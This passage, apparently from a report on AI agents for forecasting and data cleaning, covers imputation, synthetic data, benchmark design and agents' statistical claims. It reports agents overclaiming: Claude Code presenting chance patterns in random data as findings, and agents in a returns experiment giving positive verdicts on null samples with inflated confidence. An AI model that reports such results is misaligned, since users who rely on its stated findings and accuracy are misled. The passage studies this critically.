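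(9 × 36 + 3 × 0)/12 = 27.

The RMSE also falls, from 45 to 39, and the 80% prediction intervals appear to cover 85% of the outcomes because the filled months always fall inside them.

In practice, an agent might fill the gaps with one model and forecast with another. The errors in the filled months would probably still be too small, though not exactly zero, because both models learned the seasonal pattern from the same data. The agent can avoid this by scoring both its forecast and the seasonal-naive forecast on only the nine months with real counts, and stating that there were nine. Even then, the result is too optimistic if the other three months are missing because they were unusually busy.

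### Faulty electricity meters and a repair that backfired

Liang's study measures how such repairs affect forecasts of real data, using hourly electricity readings for 2016 and 2017 from twelve US buildings, two educational and two office buildings at each of three sites. The models were trained on the 2016 readings and forecast each hour of April to December 2017 a day ahead. A fixed, rule-based program, not an AI agent, found and repaired the faults, and the "AI" in the title refers to the forecasting models. The study therefore provides evidence about defects and repairs, but not about how well an agent would choose repairs.

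Liang trained each model on three versions of the 2016 data: the original (reference), a copy with deliberate faults (corrupted), and that copy after repair (remediated). The faults were single missing, negative or extreme values, and eight-hour blocks of zeros, of a constant reading or of readings 100 times too large. Liang tested every model on the same 79,178 hours, with true values from the reference data, so the program could not improve the score by altering the test.

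The repair rules use only earlier values. The program fills gaps of up to three hours with the last valid reading, and longer gaps of up to 48 hours with the median for the same weekday and hour over the previous eight weeks. It leaves anything longer blank, with a code for the reason. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). The seasonal-naive rule scores 1.040 throughout because it needs no training.

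| Model | Reference | Corrupted, 0.10% of rows | Remediated | Corrupted, 1.6% of rows | Remediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.760 | 1.415 | 0.729 | 4.545 | 0.729 |
| Random forest | 0.741 | 1.040 | 0.715 | 3.393 | 0.711 |
| Ridge regression | 0.812 | 1.192 | 0.809 | 2.843 | 0.806 |

In the lighter test, 108 bad rows out of 105,408 raised the error of gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, by 86%. One model served all twelve buildings, so a block of readings 100 times too large at one building distorted the forecasts for the others. The heavier test planted faults at a rate at the lower end of what field studies report, and all three models then did far worse than the seasonal-naive rule. The cleaned data gave slightly better forecasts than the reference data, but Liang doesn't claim that repairing the planted faults caused this. The program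 had also repaired or removed about 9,100 rows with oddities that hadn't been planted, mostly long stretches of zeros at one site.

The first version of the program had made the forecasts worse, raising the MASE by 25%, from 0.740 on the corrupted data to 0.922 after its repairs. It had removed 22,033 rows, of which only 19 were planted faults. One meter recorded in such coarse steps that its readings often stayed the same for hours, so the rule for stuck sensors deleted 97.9% of that building's training year. Other buildings really were idle at night and at weekends, and the rule for zeros deleted those hours. Liang then set each building's thresholds according to how long its readings normally stayed constant, and obtained the results in the table.

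Liang designed the second version two hours after examining the first result and tested it on the same months, so the corrected results are not independent confirmation. The thresholds came from the reference data before the faults were planted, and someone with only the faulty file wouldn't have that data. The program also had rules for the kinds of faults that were planted. These limits can't plausibly explain the fall from 1.415 to 0.729, but the repair may work less well on unfamiliar defects. The first version is the more useful warning for agents, because the script ran and its rules sounded sensible, and only a comparison of forecasts with and without the repair exposed the damage.

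### Multiple imputation

Even a good fill is a single guess, and a model fitted to the completed data has no record of how uncertain it was. Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in the 1970s, is the standard way to carry that uncertainty forward. The analyst fills the gaps several times, each time drawing at random from the values that are plausible given the observed data. The draws have to reflect both the scatter of individual months and the uncertainty in the imputation model's own parameters. The analyst then runs the same analysis on every completed dataset, averages the estimates and computes the variance of that average as

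T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

Here m is the number of completed datasets, W is the average squared standard error within them, and B is the variance of the estimates between them. If the missing values have little effect on the result, the estimates are similar and B is close to zero.

Suppose that many of the clinic's counts are missing, and that five completed datasets give estimates of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 extra visits a month from the text-message reminders, each with a standard error of 4. The average is 10, W is 16 and B is 10, so T is 16 + 1.2 × 10 = 28 and the pooled standard error is 5.3. An agent that filled the gaps only once and got the estimate of 10 would divide it by 4 and report a p-value of about 0.01, while the pooled analysis gives about 0.07.

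The same idea works for forecasts. The agent fits the model to each completed series, simulates future months from each fit and takes the prediction interval from the combined simulations. Two blank months in year 3 would hardly change the interval, but a blank December just before the forecast starts could widen it noticeably. Multiple imputation usually assumes that values are missing at random. If the clinic stopped counting on its busiest days, the filled-in counts will be too low in all five versions.

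### Four times the rows, the same information

Synthetic observations cause a larger version of this problem in statistical tests. Suppose an analysis of 60 independent observations gives a z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.2, for a p-value of 0.23. An agent then expands the dataset to 240 rows by copying every row three times. The estimate stays the same, but a test that treats the rows as independent halves the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. The z-value doubles to 2.4, and the p-value falls to 0.016.

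Random draws from a model fitted to the 60 observations give a similar result to copies, though they look more respectable. The draws scatter around the estimate from the original sample, so the new z-value is about 2.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 between repetitions. If there is no true effect, the result is still significant at the 5% level about 33% of the time with copies and about 37% with draws.

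Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove the general point. Their measure is Fisher information, which expresses how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. The probability of seeing the real and the synthetic data together is the probability of the real data times the probability of the synthetic data given the real data. The second factor depends only on the fitted generator, so once the real data are known it is the same whatever the true value of the unknown quantity. Writing X for the real data and S for the synthetic data, they obtain

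I(X, S) = I(X).

The theorem covers generators built from the sample alone. Synthetic data can add new information if the generator contains outside knowledge, such as a physical law or another clinic's records. Dale and colleagues regard this as adding prior assumptions, which the analyst has to justify like any others.

Experiments agree with the theory. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, a 2023 paper on tabular synthetic data, tested a true hypothesis about average age on synthetic data. With ordinary standard errors, the test rejected the hypothesis more than 5% of the time, and for deep-learning generators the rejection rate rose with the sample size. Corrected standard errors brought the rate back to about 5% only for the simpler statistical generators, and made real effects harder to detect. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that ordinary methods also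 give confidence intervals with the wrong coverage when applied to a mixture of real and synthetic data, and says valid methods for such mixtures are still being developed.

### When synthetic series help a forecast

In forecasting, held-out real data can show whether adding synthetic series helped. The case for adding them is strongest with a pooled model, which learns one set of parameters from many series, such as those from thirty clinics. If each clinic has only a short history, the model can learn seasonal patterns from synthetic series with realistic seasonality.

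Nixtla, a forecasting-software company, publishes benchmarks in the documentation of its own synthetic-data generator. In one, a neural network trained only on synthetic series forecast unseen real monthly series. When each real series had 48 months of history, the network's forecast error (MASE) was about 20% lower than that of the same kind of network trained only on the real data, in all ten repetitions. The advantage shrank with longer histories and reversed beyond roughly 100 months. In the other benchmark, adding synthetic series to real training data made no reliable difference over 20 repetitions. Nixtla writes that an earlier version had shown a large gain because the baseline was badly scaled and there were too few repetitions. Disclosing this makes the benchmarks more credible, although another page of Nixtla's documentation still says that augmentation helps pooled models.

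Independent evidence on whether synthetic data improves forecasts is mixed. *SynForecast* (2026), the paper on the same software, cites work by Bandara and colleagues that found it improved pooled models when training data was limited. Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) carried out a much larger test in *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, with 4,218 runs of five forecasting models on seven public datasets. They generated general-purpose series in four styles and always tested on real data. When the models had all the real training data, adding the synthetic series made forecasts worse in 67% of trials.

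That average depends heavily on the choice of models. TimesNet and iTransformer, which learn from several variables jointly, improved in 67% and 71% of trials, while the simple linear model DLinear improved in only 7%. The losses were also larger than the gains. With one synthetic sample for every real one, the mean squared error fell by 2.3% for TimesNet and 1.6% for iTransformer but rose by 19.2% for DLinear. Synthetic series with both a seasonal pattern and a trend did the least harm, probably because the test data had the same structure.

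Cazaux and colleagues also cut the real training data to 10% or 25%, where augmentation should help most. Augmentation beat training on the reduced real data alone in 4 of 16 combinations for TimesNet and 3 of 16 for iTransformer. In their most striking result, TimesNet trained on a tenth of a weather dataset plus synthetic series had an error of 0.2841, compared with 0.2850 when trained on all the real data. This 0.3% difference is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs, and they plotted the best of the three amounts of synthetic data they tried. The two results look roughly equal, though matching the full dataset's performance with a tenth of the real data would still be useful.

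None of this applies to a model fitted to one series alone, such as exponential smoothing on the clinic's visits. Added series can't change such a model because it shares no parameters with them. When Nixtla added sixteen synthetic series to a well-known record of airline passengers, the forecast didn't change. Synthetic data can still help a single-series model in one established way, which *SynForecast* describes. An analyst can make many resampled versions of the series, fit exponential smoothing to each and average the forecasts. This can make the forecast less sensitive to chance variation in the observed data, but it adds no new information about the clinic.

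An agent's claim that its synthetic series resemble the real ones is not evidence of quality when the method guarantees the resemblance. In Nixtla's *Data augmentation with real datasets*, the program rescales every generated series to match its source's mean, standard deviation and month-to-month or hour-to-hour correlation, but other properties can still be badly wrong. For one hourly series with a minimum of 12, the synthetic versions had an average minimum of −947, which would be impossible for a count of patients. Chen and colleagues use the term "semantic drift" for the general problem of generated data that look plausible but lose the trend or seasonal pattern. They consider a language model's opinion of the data a weak check and prefer to test the resulting forecasts. One agent in their survey, DCATS, selects related real series instead of inventing values.

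### How agents fill gaps, and how researchers grade them

Akimov, Nwadike and colleagues (2025) describe a system called the AI Data Scientist. Its cleaning component fills simple, random gaps in numerical columns with the mean or median. For more structured gaps, it uses a random forest or MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which predicts each incomplete column from the others in turn. In categorical columns, it usually inserts the most frequent label, but it can create a separate "missing" category where the absence of a value may be informative.

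These are common choices for a table of customers. In a monthly series, filling gaps with the mean would erase the seasonal pattern, as in the clinic example. Using MICE does not by itself provide the benefits of multiple imputation. In this system, each component passes its transformed data to the next, and a later one accepts hypotheses at p < 0.05. If only one completed version of the data reaches that test, the p-values will not account for uncertainty in the filled values. Cleaning also comes first, so the filled values can be based partly on test data unless someone has already set that data aside.

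Researchers often grade data cleaning in ways that reveal little about whether the filled values are right. In *SOP-Agent*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-4 agent that follows a written procedure. It cleaned four public tables, including laptop prices and vehicle emissions, ten times each. Its instructions were to fill gaps with a random forest, and its success rate was 100%, compared with 87.5% for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. A run counted as a success if the final table contained no empty or non-numerical cells, so a script that wrote zero into every gap would have passed. The test of outlier removal checked only whether the table had lost rows beyond the duplicates, so deleting any other row would also have passed. The 100% success rate shows that GPT-4 could reliably produce a table that a regression program will accept.

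A stricter and much better test damages clean data, then compares the repairs with the originals. *TabClean* (2026), which used GPT-5.3-Codex to write cleaning programs, counts a damaged cell as a miss if the repair is wrong. But it scores a blank cell the same whether it is filled with a wrong number or left blank. The wrong number is often worse for a forecaster, because people who later use the data can't see that the value was missing.

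Cleaned data that is closer to the original values does not always produce better forecasts. In *AegisTS*, Shi, Khayati and colleagues (2026) measured both closeness and forecast quality for a system that learns by trial and error which cleaning tools to apply and in what order, without a language model. On a dataset of oil temperatures from heavy machinery, a competing method came closer to the true values, with a normalised squared error of 0.0058 against 0.0082 for AegisTS. But on a forecasting score from 0 to 1, the competing method's cleaning produced a gain of only 0.015, compared with 0.167 for AegisTS. Randomly chosen sequences of cleaning tools raised the score by 0.164, so this dataset offers little evidence that the learned choices were better than chance. On a second forecasting dataset, the random sequences lowered the score and AegisTS raised it.

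Language models may also have seen public test tables in training. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) examines whether correct repairs come from evidence in the table or from the model's knowledge of the world. In one test, the table assigned directors to well-known films. Commercial models given a standard prompt changed 68% to 100% of these entries towards the real-world credits. When explicitly instructed to rely on the table, they changed between 0% and 40%. This knowledge helps models correct misspelt film credits but not fill in a private clinic's missing August figures, so high scores on familiar tables may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

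The clinic's situation most resembles the one in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026), where the cleaner has no correct version of the data to consult. Fadlallah compared seven set-ups in 126 runs on financial, clinical and environmental data. On deliberately damaged data, a conventional program that profiles each column and applies fixed checks detected errors best, with an F1 score of 0.561. (F1 combines the share of flagged cells that are wrong with the share of wrong cells that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) The best set-up with a language model scored 0.421. It made no harmful changes, but it also made no direct repairs, so the experiment can't show whether its filled values would have been good.

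## Benchmark tests of forecasting agents

A forecasting benchmark gives every competitor the same series with the last part hidden, and scores their forecasts against the hidden values. The agent can't choose the test months or the measure to make its forecasts look better. But an agent that calls a strong forecasting model inherits most of that model's accuracy, so its score is evidence about the agent itself only if the benchmark also scores that model alone.

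### Three results from 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested TimeSeriesScientist, the four-role system from the clinic example, with GPT-4o making the decisions. They used eight public datasets on electricity, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. They took 25 slices of 512 past values from each dataset and forecast 96 to 720 steps ahead, or 24 to 60 weeks for influenza. On average, the system's mean absolute error (MAE) was 38.2% lower than that of the best of five language models and 10.4% lower than that of statistical methods.

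The 38.2% improvement is over weak baselines. On one of the electricity datasets, four of the five language models had a mean absolute percentage error above 100%, which is worse than forecasting zero for every hour (exactly 100%). On another electricity dataset, Claude 3.7 had a lower percentage error than TimeSeriesScientist (32.2% against 40.2%), although Claude's MAE was higher.

The 10.4% is more informative, but it comes from a comparison with only three statistical methods, and Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they tuned them. At short horizons, linear regression matched or slightly beat the system. The comparison included no pretrained forecasting model. A useful control would have been an ordinary program that tries all 21 models in the system's library on the validation data and keeps the best. Zhao and colleagues instead switched off parts of their own system. The error rose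 by 41.8% without data cleaning, by 36.2% without the search over settings and by 28.3% without the initial analysis. These steps clearly matter, but a fixed script might carry them out just as well. The 25 slices are also far from independent. The influenza dataset has only 966 weekly values, so any two stretches of 572 weeks (512 values plus a 60-week forecast) share at least 178 values.

Yeh, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Agents*, used the language model for a narrower task. Their system, DCATS, forecasts traffic at one road sensor, and GPT-4 Turbo chooses which other California sensors to include in the forecasting model's training data. GPT-4 Turbo reads descriptions of nearby and similar sensors (city, freeway, number of lanes) and makes five proposals. It then receives the validation error for each and makes new proposals until the error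 stops falling. In tests on 60 randomly chosen sensors with a three-hour forecast horizon, the error fell by about 6% on average. The reduction in mean absolute error (MAE) ranged from 3.8% to 8.3% across four small forecasting models.

The baseline was the same model trained on all the sensors together. DCATS fine-tunes that model on the chosen sensors, after removing the most anomalous 10% of their data. Yeh and colleagues didn't test a program that always fine-tunes on the five most similar sensors, which might gain as much. The choice of forecasting model mattered more than the agent. Without the agent, replacing the linear model with UltraSTF, the best of the four, cut the MAE by 20%. UltraSTF alone also beat each of the other three models even when they were fine-tuned with DCATS.

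Garza and Rosillo entered TimeCopilot in GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 24 datasets and more than 144,000 series. They report the best overall result among publicly reproducible entries, for about $24 of computing. For every series, the entry took the median of the forecasts from three pretrained models (Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex). The result is good evidence for a cheap ensemble, but it doesn't measure the agent's judgement, because the agent's language model had no part in it.

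### The same forecasting models with and without an agent

In autumn 2026, two groups built agents on pretrained forecasting models, which can forecast a new series without further training, and published the comparison missing from the earlier work. They used three benchmarks: GIFT-Eval, TIME (98 tasks from 50 datasets) and fev-bench (100 tasks). Each score below is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the model's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divided by the seasonal-naive forecast's MASE on the same task. A score of 1 means the model did no better overall than copying the previous season over the same test period.

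*Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose a forecasting method for each forecast. Its options were five pretrained models and the seasonal-naive rule, and it saw 18 summary statistics of the series instead of the raw numbers. The test covered 29 of the 97 GIFT-Eval configurations, those with 500 to 5,000 forecasts each.

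Without any feedback, the language model's choices scored 0.758 (lower is better). Four of the five pretrained models did better when used alone for everything, and the best, TiRex-2, scored 0.728. A simple average of the five models' forecasts scored 0.731. The language model did slightly worse than the mean of the five individual scores, 0.750, so reading the summary statistics did not improve its choices.

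Wang and colleagues then gave the agent two kinds of feedback. After each forecast, it could see how all six methods had done on similar past forecasts, and a small neural network trained on the accumulated errors ranked the methods for the current series. The agent's score improved to 0.679, which was 6.8% lower than TiRex-2's, and its MAE was 9.1% lower. But the agent did worse than TiRex-2 on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures accuracy across the full range of predicted outcomes (0.497 versus 0.489, where lower is better).

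The gain takes time to build up. The agent's average error was 3.8% lower with feedback than without it after 25 completed forecasts, and 8.6% lower after 500. The 3.8% reduction only brings the agent roughly level with TiRex-2, and a single clinic that forecasts once a month would need two years to complete 25 forecasts.

Two features of the experiment make the size of the gain uncertain. Every version of the agent included the language model, so it is unclear whether the neural network alone could have picked methods equally well. More seriously, the agent finished all the forecasts for one series before starting the next, because GIFT-Eval has no common timeline across series. It may have learned which method did well for one electricity customer in December before choosing a method for another customer's forecast in June. The feedback contained errors rather than future values, which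 makes the problem smaller, but a real user in June would not have had that feedback.

*TIMERSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) gave the agent more freedom. The study used Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, with Google's pretrained model TimesFM 3.0. The agent can't change TimesFM itself, but it can write code that transforms the inputs, adds features or corrects the outputs. It tests each version on earlier parts of the series, reads the errors and revises, for up to six rounds. Performance on a separate set of later historical windows determines which versions are kept. For each new forecast, a fixed rule picks the version that did best under similar past conditions.

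The table compares the two studies. The fev-bench scores are converted from the benchmark's published "skill scores", which are percentage improvements over the seasonal-naive forecast.

| Test | Best fixed model | Agent without feedback | Agent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, 29 configurations | TiRex-2: 0.728 | 0.758 (4% worse) | 0.679 (6.8% better) |
| TIME, 98 tasks | TimesFM 3.0: 0.640 | 0.650 (1.6% worse) | 0.630 (1.5% better) |
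| fev-bench, 100 tasks | TimesFM 3.0: 0.622 | 0.695 (12% worse) | 0.594 (4.5% better) |

In the middle column for TIME and fev-bench, the agent proposed as many versions as in the last column but couldn't revise them based on their errors. Sensible-sounding ideas from a very capable model then made the forecasts worse on both benchmarks. The history for Covid case reports shows how this can happen. The agent first tried a logarithmic transformation, a textbook choice for a series that grows in proportion to its size, which raised the error on the historical windows from 3.92 to 4.18. It then saw from the past errors that the forecasts extrapolated growth too far, so it blended in a damped trend and reduced the error to 2.96.

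The gain on TIME is small in practical terms. If the seasonal-naive forecast misses by 24 visits a month, TimesFM alone would miss by 15.4 and the agent's version by 15.1. Most of the gain may also come from one series. Liu and colleagues report that the agent cut the error on one task by 69%, from 0.757 to 0.234, by writing its own predictor. The series consists of monthly seasonal factors for car production, which statisticians use to remove seasonal effects from the real data, so a strong calendar pattern is expected. Judging by its name and the measures reported for it, the task appears to belong to TIME. If so, it accounts for more than three-quarters of the average improvement, and the reduction on the other 97 tasks is only about 0.3%.

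The 4.5% gap on fev-bench is more substantial, though the benchmark's maintainers had not yet merged the entry into their public results. It also comes from comparing a system adapted to each task with a model used without adaptation. Conventional fine-tuning or an automatic ensemble, given the same historical windows, might close part of the gap.

Results with other components suggest that the forecasting model matters at least as much as the agent. Claude Code improved the TIME score of LPTM, a weaker pretrained model, from 0.669 to 0.641, but TimesFM 3.0 scores 0.640 without an agent.

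### Information that is not in the series

Agents have a clearer advantage when they can use information that the forecasting model lacks. TimesFM forecast about 195 orders from one customer in a supply-chain dataset for 4 July 2024, but the customer placed none. Liu and colleagues' agent used its general knowledge to write a rule for four American holidays. The rule sets a customer's forecast to zero on those days only if that customer's series has at least four past observations on them and at least 80% of those observations were zero. Together with some smaller corrections, the rule reduced the error on the whole task by 6.7%.

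The largest gain from such knowledge comes from a travel company. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, all of them at Trip.com, used daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. Their agent starts from a TimesFM forecast and may only scale, shift, cap or replace values within the forecast period, so the original forecast stays available for comparison. It logs each change with its reason. In the test, three methods forecast the 23 days from 1 February 2026, which included the Spring Festival:

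| Method | MAE, all 23 days | MAE, 9 holiday days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent revising TimesFM | 119 | 102 |
| Prophet with holiday information | 342 | 507 |
| TimesFM alone | 530 | 857 |

TimesFM predicted that sales would stay as high during the holiday as in the busy weeks before it, but they collapsed. Prophet included a holiday effect, but it did not match the depth of the fall. The agent looked up the same lunar calendar days in earlier years and replaced two parts of the forecast.

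Liao and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a seasonal-naive forecast aligned to the lunar calendar, which would use the same information and take only a few lines of code. An ordinary seasonal-naive forecast would copy the wrong days, because the Spring Festival moved from 29 January in 2025 to 17 February in 2026. The agent may well have beaten the aligned forecast, since sales also change from year to year. The test also covers only one holiday on one route, which is a single event however many days it lasts. It does show that a pretrained model can fail badly at a holiday whose date planners know in advance.

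### Engineering tasks and questions about series

A forecasting project involves many steps before the forecast itself. *TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 34 engineering challenges, some from competitions on the website Kaggle and others about using or translating research code. A submission counted as valid if the grading program returned any score. On Kaggle challenges, it counted as reasonable if it beat the median of the public leaderboard. On the others, it only had to be a genuine attempt rather than invented output in the right format.

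With GPT-4.1 and the agent program AIDE, 57.3% of submissions were valid and 12.5% were reasonable. On a smaller set of six challenges, OpenAI's o3 produced valid submissions 94.4% of the time, while Claude 3.7 had the highest share of reasonable submissions, at 38.9%. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The gap between valid and reasonable submissions is the more lasting finding, because a user who only checks that the agent delivered a file would miss it.

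Cai and colleagues also conclude that agents don't improve with more time, but their sample is too small to establish an improvement or rule one out. GPT-4.1 made reasonable submissions in 27.8% of attempts with four hours and about 50% with twelve. With six challenges and three repetitions of each, those rates correspond to 5 and about 9 of 18 attempts.

An agent must also read a time series correctly before choosing a forecasting model. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, June 2026) tested this with 2,746 multiple-choice questions from two collections. The questions are about features such as trend, seasonality and anomalies, and don't ask for forecasts. The table shows the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

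| What the model received | TimeSeriesExam | TSFU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers, no code | 65.3% | 55.6% |
| Code, no raw numbers | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| Both | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.1% | 29.3% |

If the model solved some questions and guessed the rest at random, it solved about 63% of the first collection and 51% of the second, even with both kinds of access. Code doesn't always help. Qwen3-next-80b, which is weaker at programming, scored 63.5% with the raw numbers and 56.4% with code alone. Part of gpt-oss-120b's gain from code may come from the limit on answer length, which on TimeSeriesExam cut off 26.8% of its answers from raw numbers but only 4.2% of its answers with code.

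Rechtorík and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b classify the mistakes, after checking its labels against their own on 36 examples. Models without code mostly failed because they had no workable method. Models with code often chose a suitable statistical test but misread its result. In a forecasting project, such a mistake might lead an agent to remove a trend that isn't there, and the script would run without an error message. An agent's code therefore doesn't show whether the agent understood the output.

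### Why old series can overstate skill

Most benchmarks use archives of series whose outcomes are already public. A pretrained forecasting model may have trained on the test values, as in the comparison of two Moirai versions described earlier, or on related series from the same months. For example, training on one city's electricity demand during a heat wave gives a model information about a neighbouring city's demand that week, even if the neighbouring city's series was not in the training data.

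An agent's language model is another way for knowledge of the outcomes to enter the test. Its training data covers the pandemic, the energy crisis and the results of old forecasting competitions. When an agent in 2026 chooses a damped trend for Covid forecasts, the idea may come from the errors in its log or from training data that describes how the waves ended. Both are possible in the example above, and the test can't distinguish between them. An agent with internet access, which Cai and colleagues allowed, could also look up the result.

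Comparing the same forecasting model with and without an agent removes part of this problem, because both versions benefit from anything the model memorized in training. The comparison doesn't help when the agent chooses among several models. If one of the five in Wang and colleagues' experiment had been trained on a test dataset, it would have had unusually low errors there, and the agent would have learned from feedback to prefer it. The advantage would disappear on new data. Nothing in the published results indicates that this happened, but the experiment couldn't have detected it.

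Cai and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4.1 was with their challenges and found no significant difference from MLE-bench, an older benchmark of Kaggle competitions. This only means that the model knew the new tasks about as well as another set of public tasks. They also argue that the agents' poor results make it unlikely that they relied much on memorised solutions, which is reasonable for those agents but won't hold for better agents.

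### Fresh, withheld and future test data

The simplest remedy is to build a benchmark from series that no model has seen. Somebody has to find, clean and document the data, and once the benchmark is published, developers can train new models on it. TIME, for example, appeared in February 2026. Liu and colleagues use it to compare models including Toto 2.0, from May, and QiYao-M, from September, whose developers could have trained on it. There is no sign that they did, but a reader can no longer rule it out from the dates alone.

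Another option is to publish the training data and keep the test values secret, as Kaggle does. This protects against direct training on the answers as long as the values stay secret. However, the organisers have to score every submission themselves, and outsiders can't examine where a forecast went wrong or reuse the test. Cai and colleagues had to make new splits from the public part of the Kaggle data, so they warn against comparing their agents directly with the human leaderboards. A team that submits a hundred versions can still pick one that scored well by luck. If the secret values are from last year, the language model may already know what happened, or the same numbers may be available somewhere else.

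Only forecasts registered before the outcome exists avoid all of these problems. On TS-Arena, a public platform, entrants submit forecasts for live series, and the platform scores them when the real values arrive. Timestamps prove that the forecasts were submitted before the values were measured, so neither the forecasting model nor the language model can have seen those values.

The main drawback of live tests is that they take time. For hourly electricity demand a day ahead, the first results are available the next day. For the clinic's yearly forecasts, the 13 successive starting points used earlier would take two years to score, and by then the language model's developer would probably have replaced it. Live tests also cover only one stretch of history. A thousand series that all go through the same mild winter provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. Researchers can't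 rerun a live test with one component removed, so to compare an agent with and without feedback, they have to enter both versions from the start. Organisers also need rules for handling live data sources that break down or revise their numbers.

Archives are good enough for developing agents and finding out which parts of a system matter. However, the problems above could explain a gain as small as one or two percent on an archive. Such a gain would be much more convincing if it also appeared in a few months of registered forecasts at short horizons.

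### The accuracy figure that the agent reports

Even a perfect benchmark of this kind tests only the forecast. Users are also told how accurate the forecast will be, and they have no hidden values to check that claim against. Liu and colleagues publish enough detail for two tasks to compare such a claim with the outcome. The middle column shows how much lower the chosen pipeline's error was than that of TimesFM alone on the historical windows used to choose it. The last column shows the error reduction that the complete system achieved on the test.

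| Task | Reduction on the selection windows | Reduction on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Covid reports | 25% | 8% |
| Parking spaces | 2% | 5.5% |

For the Covid series, an agent that honestly reported its historical result would have told its user to expect a 25% improvement, about three times the 8% that followed. Some of the difference would come from choosing the best of several versions on those historical windows, and more from changing conditions. For parking, the historical figure was too low, so users can't correct for the problem by discounting every claim by the same amount. The benchmark doesn't score these claims, so the agent would get the same score whether it told its user 25%, 8% or nothing.

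Zhao and colleagues compared TimeSeriesScientist's reports in pairs with reports from the five language models, on the soundness of the analysis, the justification of the models, coherence, usefulness and structure. TimeSeriesScientist won more than 80% of the comparisons on soundness. None of the five criteria measures whether the accuracy stated in the report matches the accuracy on new data. A benchmark could test this with little extra work by requiring each agent to submit an expected MAE with its forecast and scoring the gap between that number and the actual error.

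## Experiments on data with little or no signal

Benchmarks rarely score the claims agents make about their own results. These claims are easier to score on null data, which a researcher has simulated or shuffled so that the relationship the agent looks for is absent. Any claim to have found that relationship is therefore false.

### Twenty tests on noise

With five independent tests of text-message reminders that do nothing, the clinic's agent had a 23% chance of a false finding. With twenty independent tests on null data, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

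1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

When an agent runs 20 independent tests on data with no signal, the smallest p-value has a median of 0.034, so an agent that reports only its best result will more often than not report one that looks significant at the 0.05 level. With 59 tests, the probability of at least one such result is 95%.

The calculation assumes that each test is valid and independent of the others. Tests on related outcomes, such as monthly visits and monthly revenue, tend to produce false alarms together, which lowers the 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The expected number of false alarms in twenty tests is still one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It also works when the tests are related, but only if every test is counted.

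In an informal trial described in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all random noise, and asked Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns. The agent reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). It corrected for multiple comparisons only after Kucharski remarked that it had compared a lot of things. It then counted about 25 tests, multiplied 0.019 by 25 to get 0.475, and withdrew the finding.

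A fresh session on the same data then produced different findings. It reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), and that screen time went with more walking among professionals but less among the unemployed. Each finding came with an explanation, for instance that women may count more activities as leisure. Correcting for the number of tests would not have exposed the claim about women, because 0.0001 × 25 is only 0.0025. But that claim conflicts with the first session, which reported running all the group comparisons and finding the strongest result for education. At least one of the two analyses was probably faulty or incomplete. Kucharski doesn't name the model, and two sessions on one dataset can't show how often this happens.

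### Will the model beat the historical mean?

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Chang Liu) tests agents' claims about their own forecasts more directly than any of the benchmarks. In this November 2026 experiment, each agent received 700 simulated months of returns on an asset and eight possible predictors. The predictors had no names, and Liu randomly changed their units and signs so that the agent couldn't recognise a known series. The agent could make up to 40 calls to run code and evaluate specifications.

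At the end, the agent submitted a forecasting model and a verdict. It could conclude that the model would beat the historical mean (the average of all returns up to the forecast date), that it would not, or that the returns were unpredictable. A separate program then scored the model on the next 360 months, which the agent couldn't access, and refitted it every 12 months. The historical mean is the baseline here, as the seasonal-naive forecast is for the clinic.

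Of the 350 samples, 110 were null. In the rest, one of the eight predictors had a real but weak effect on the next month's return, with an R-squared of 0.25%, 0.5% or 1%. Even the strongest of these effects is hard to detect, because its expected t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) over 700 months is about √(700 × 0.01) = 2.6.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same samples, using nine separate regressions, one for each predictor and one for the average return of the past 12 months. The test applies Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. A lone predictor then needs a t-value of about 2.8 to pass, so the test should find the strongest signal roughly half the time.

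Three of the agents used commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The fourth used Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller open model. A positive verdict in the table means that the agent expected its forecasting model to beat the historical mean or, for the regression test, that the test found a predictor.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sol | Terra | Qwen3-32B | Regression test |
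|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdicts, 110 null samples | 34% | 16% | 44% | 35% | 8% |
| Positive verdicts, 80 samples with an R-squared of 1% | 74% | 57% | 84% | 44% | 56% |
| Model beat the mean after a positive verdict | 41% | 48% | 35% | 8% | – |
| Average probability that the agent gave for this | 59% | 69% | 66% | 54% | – |

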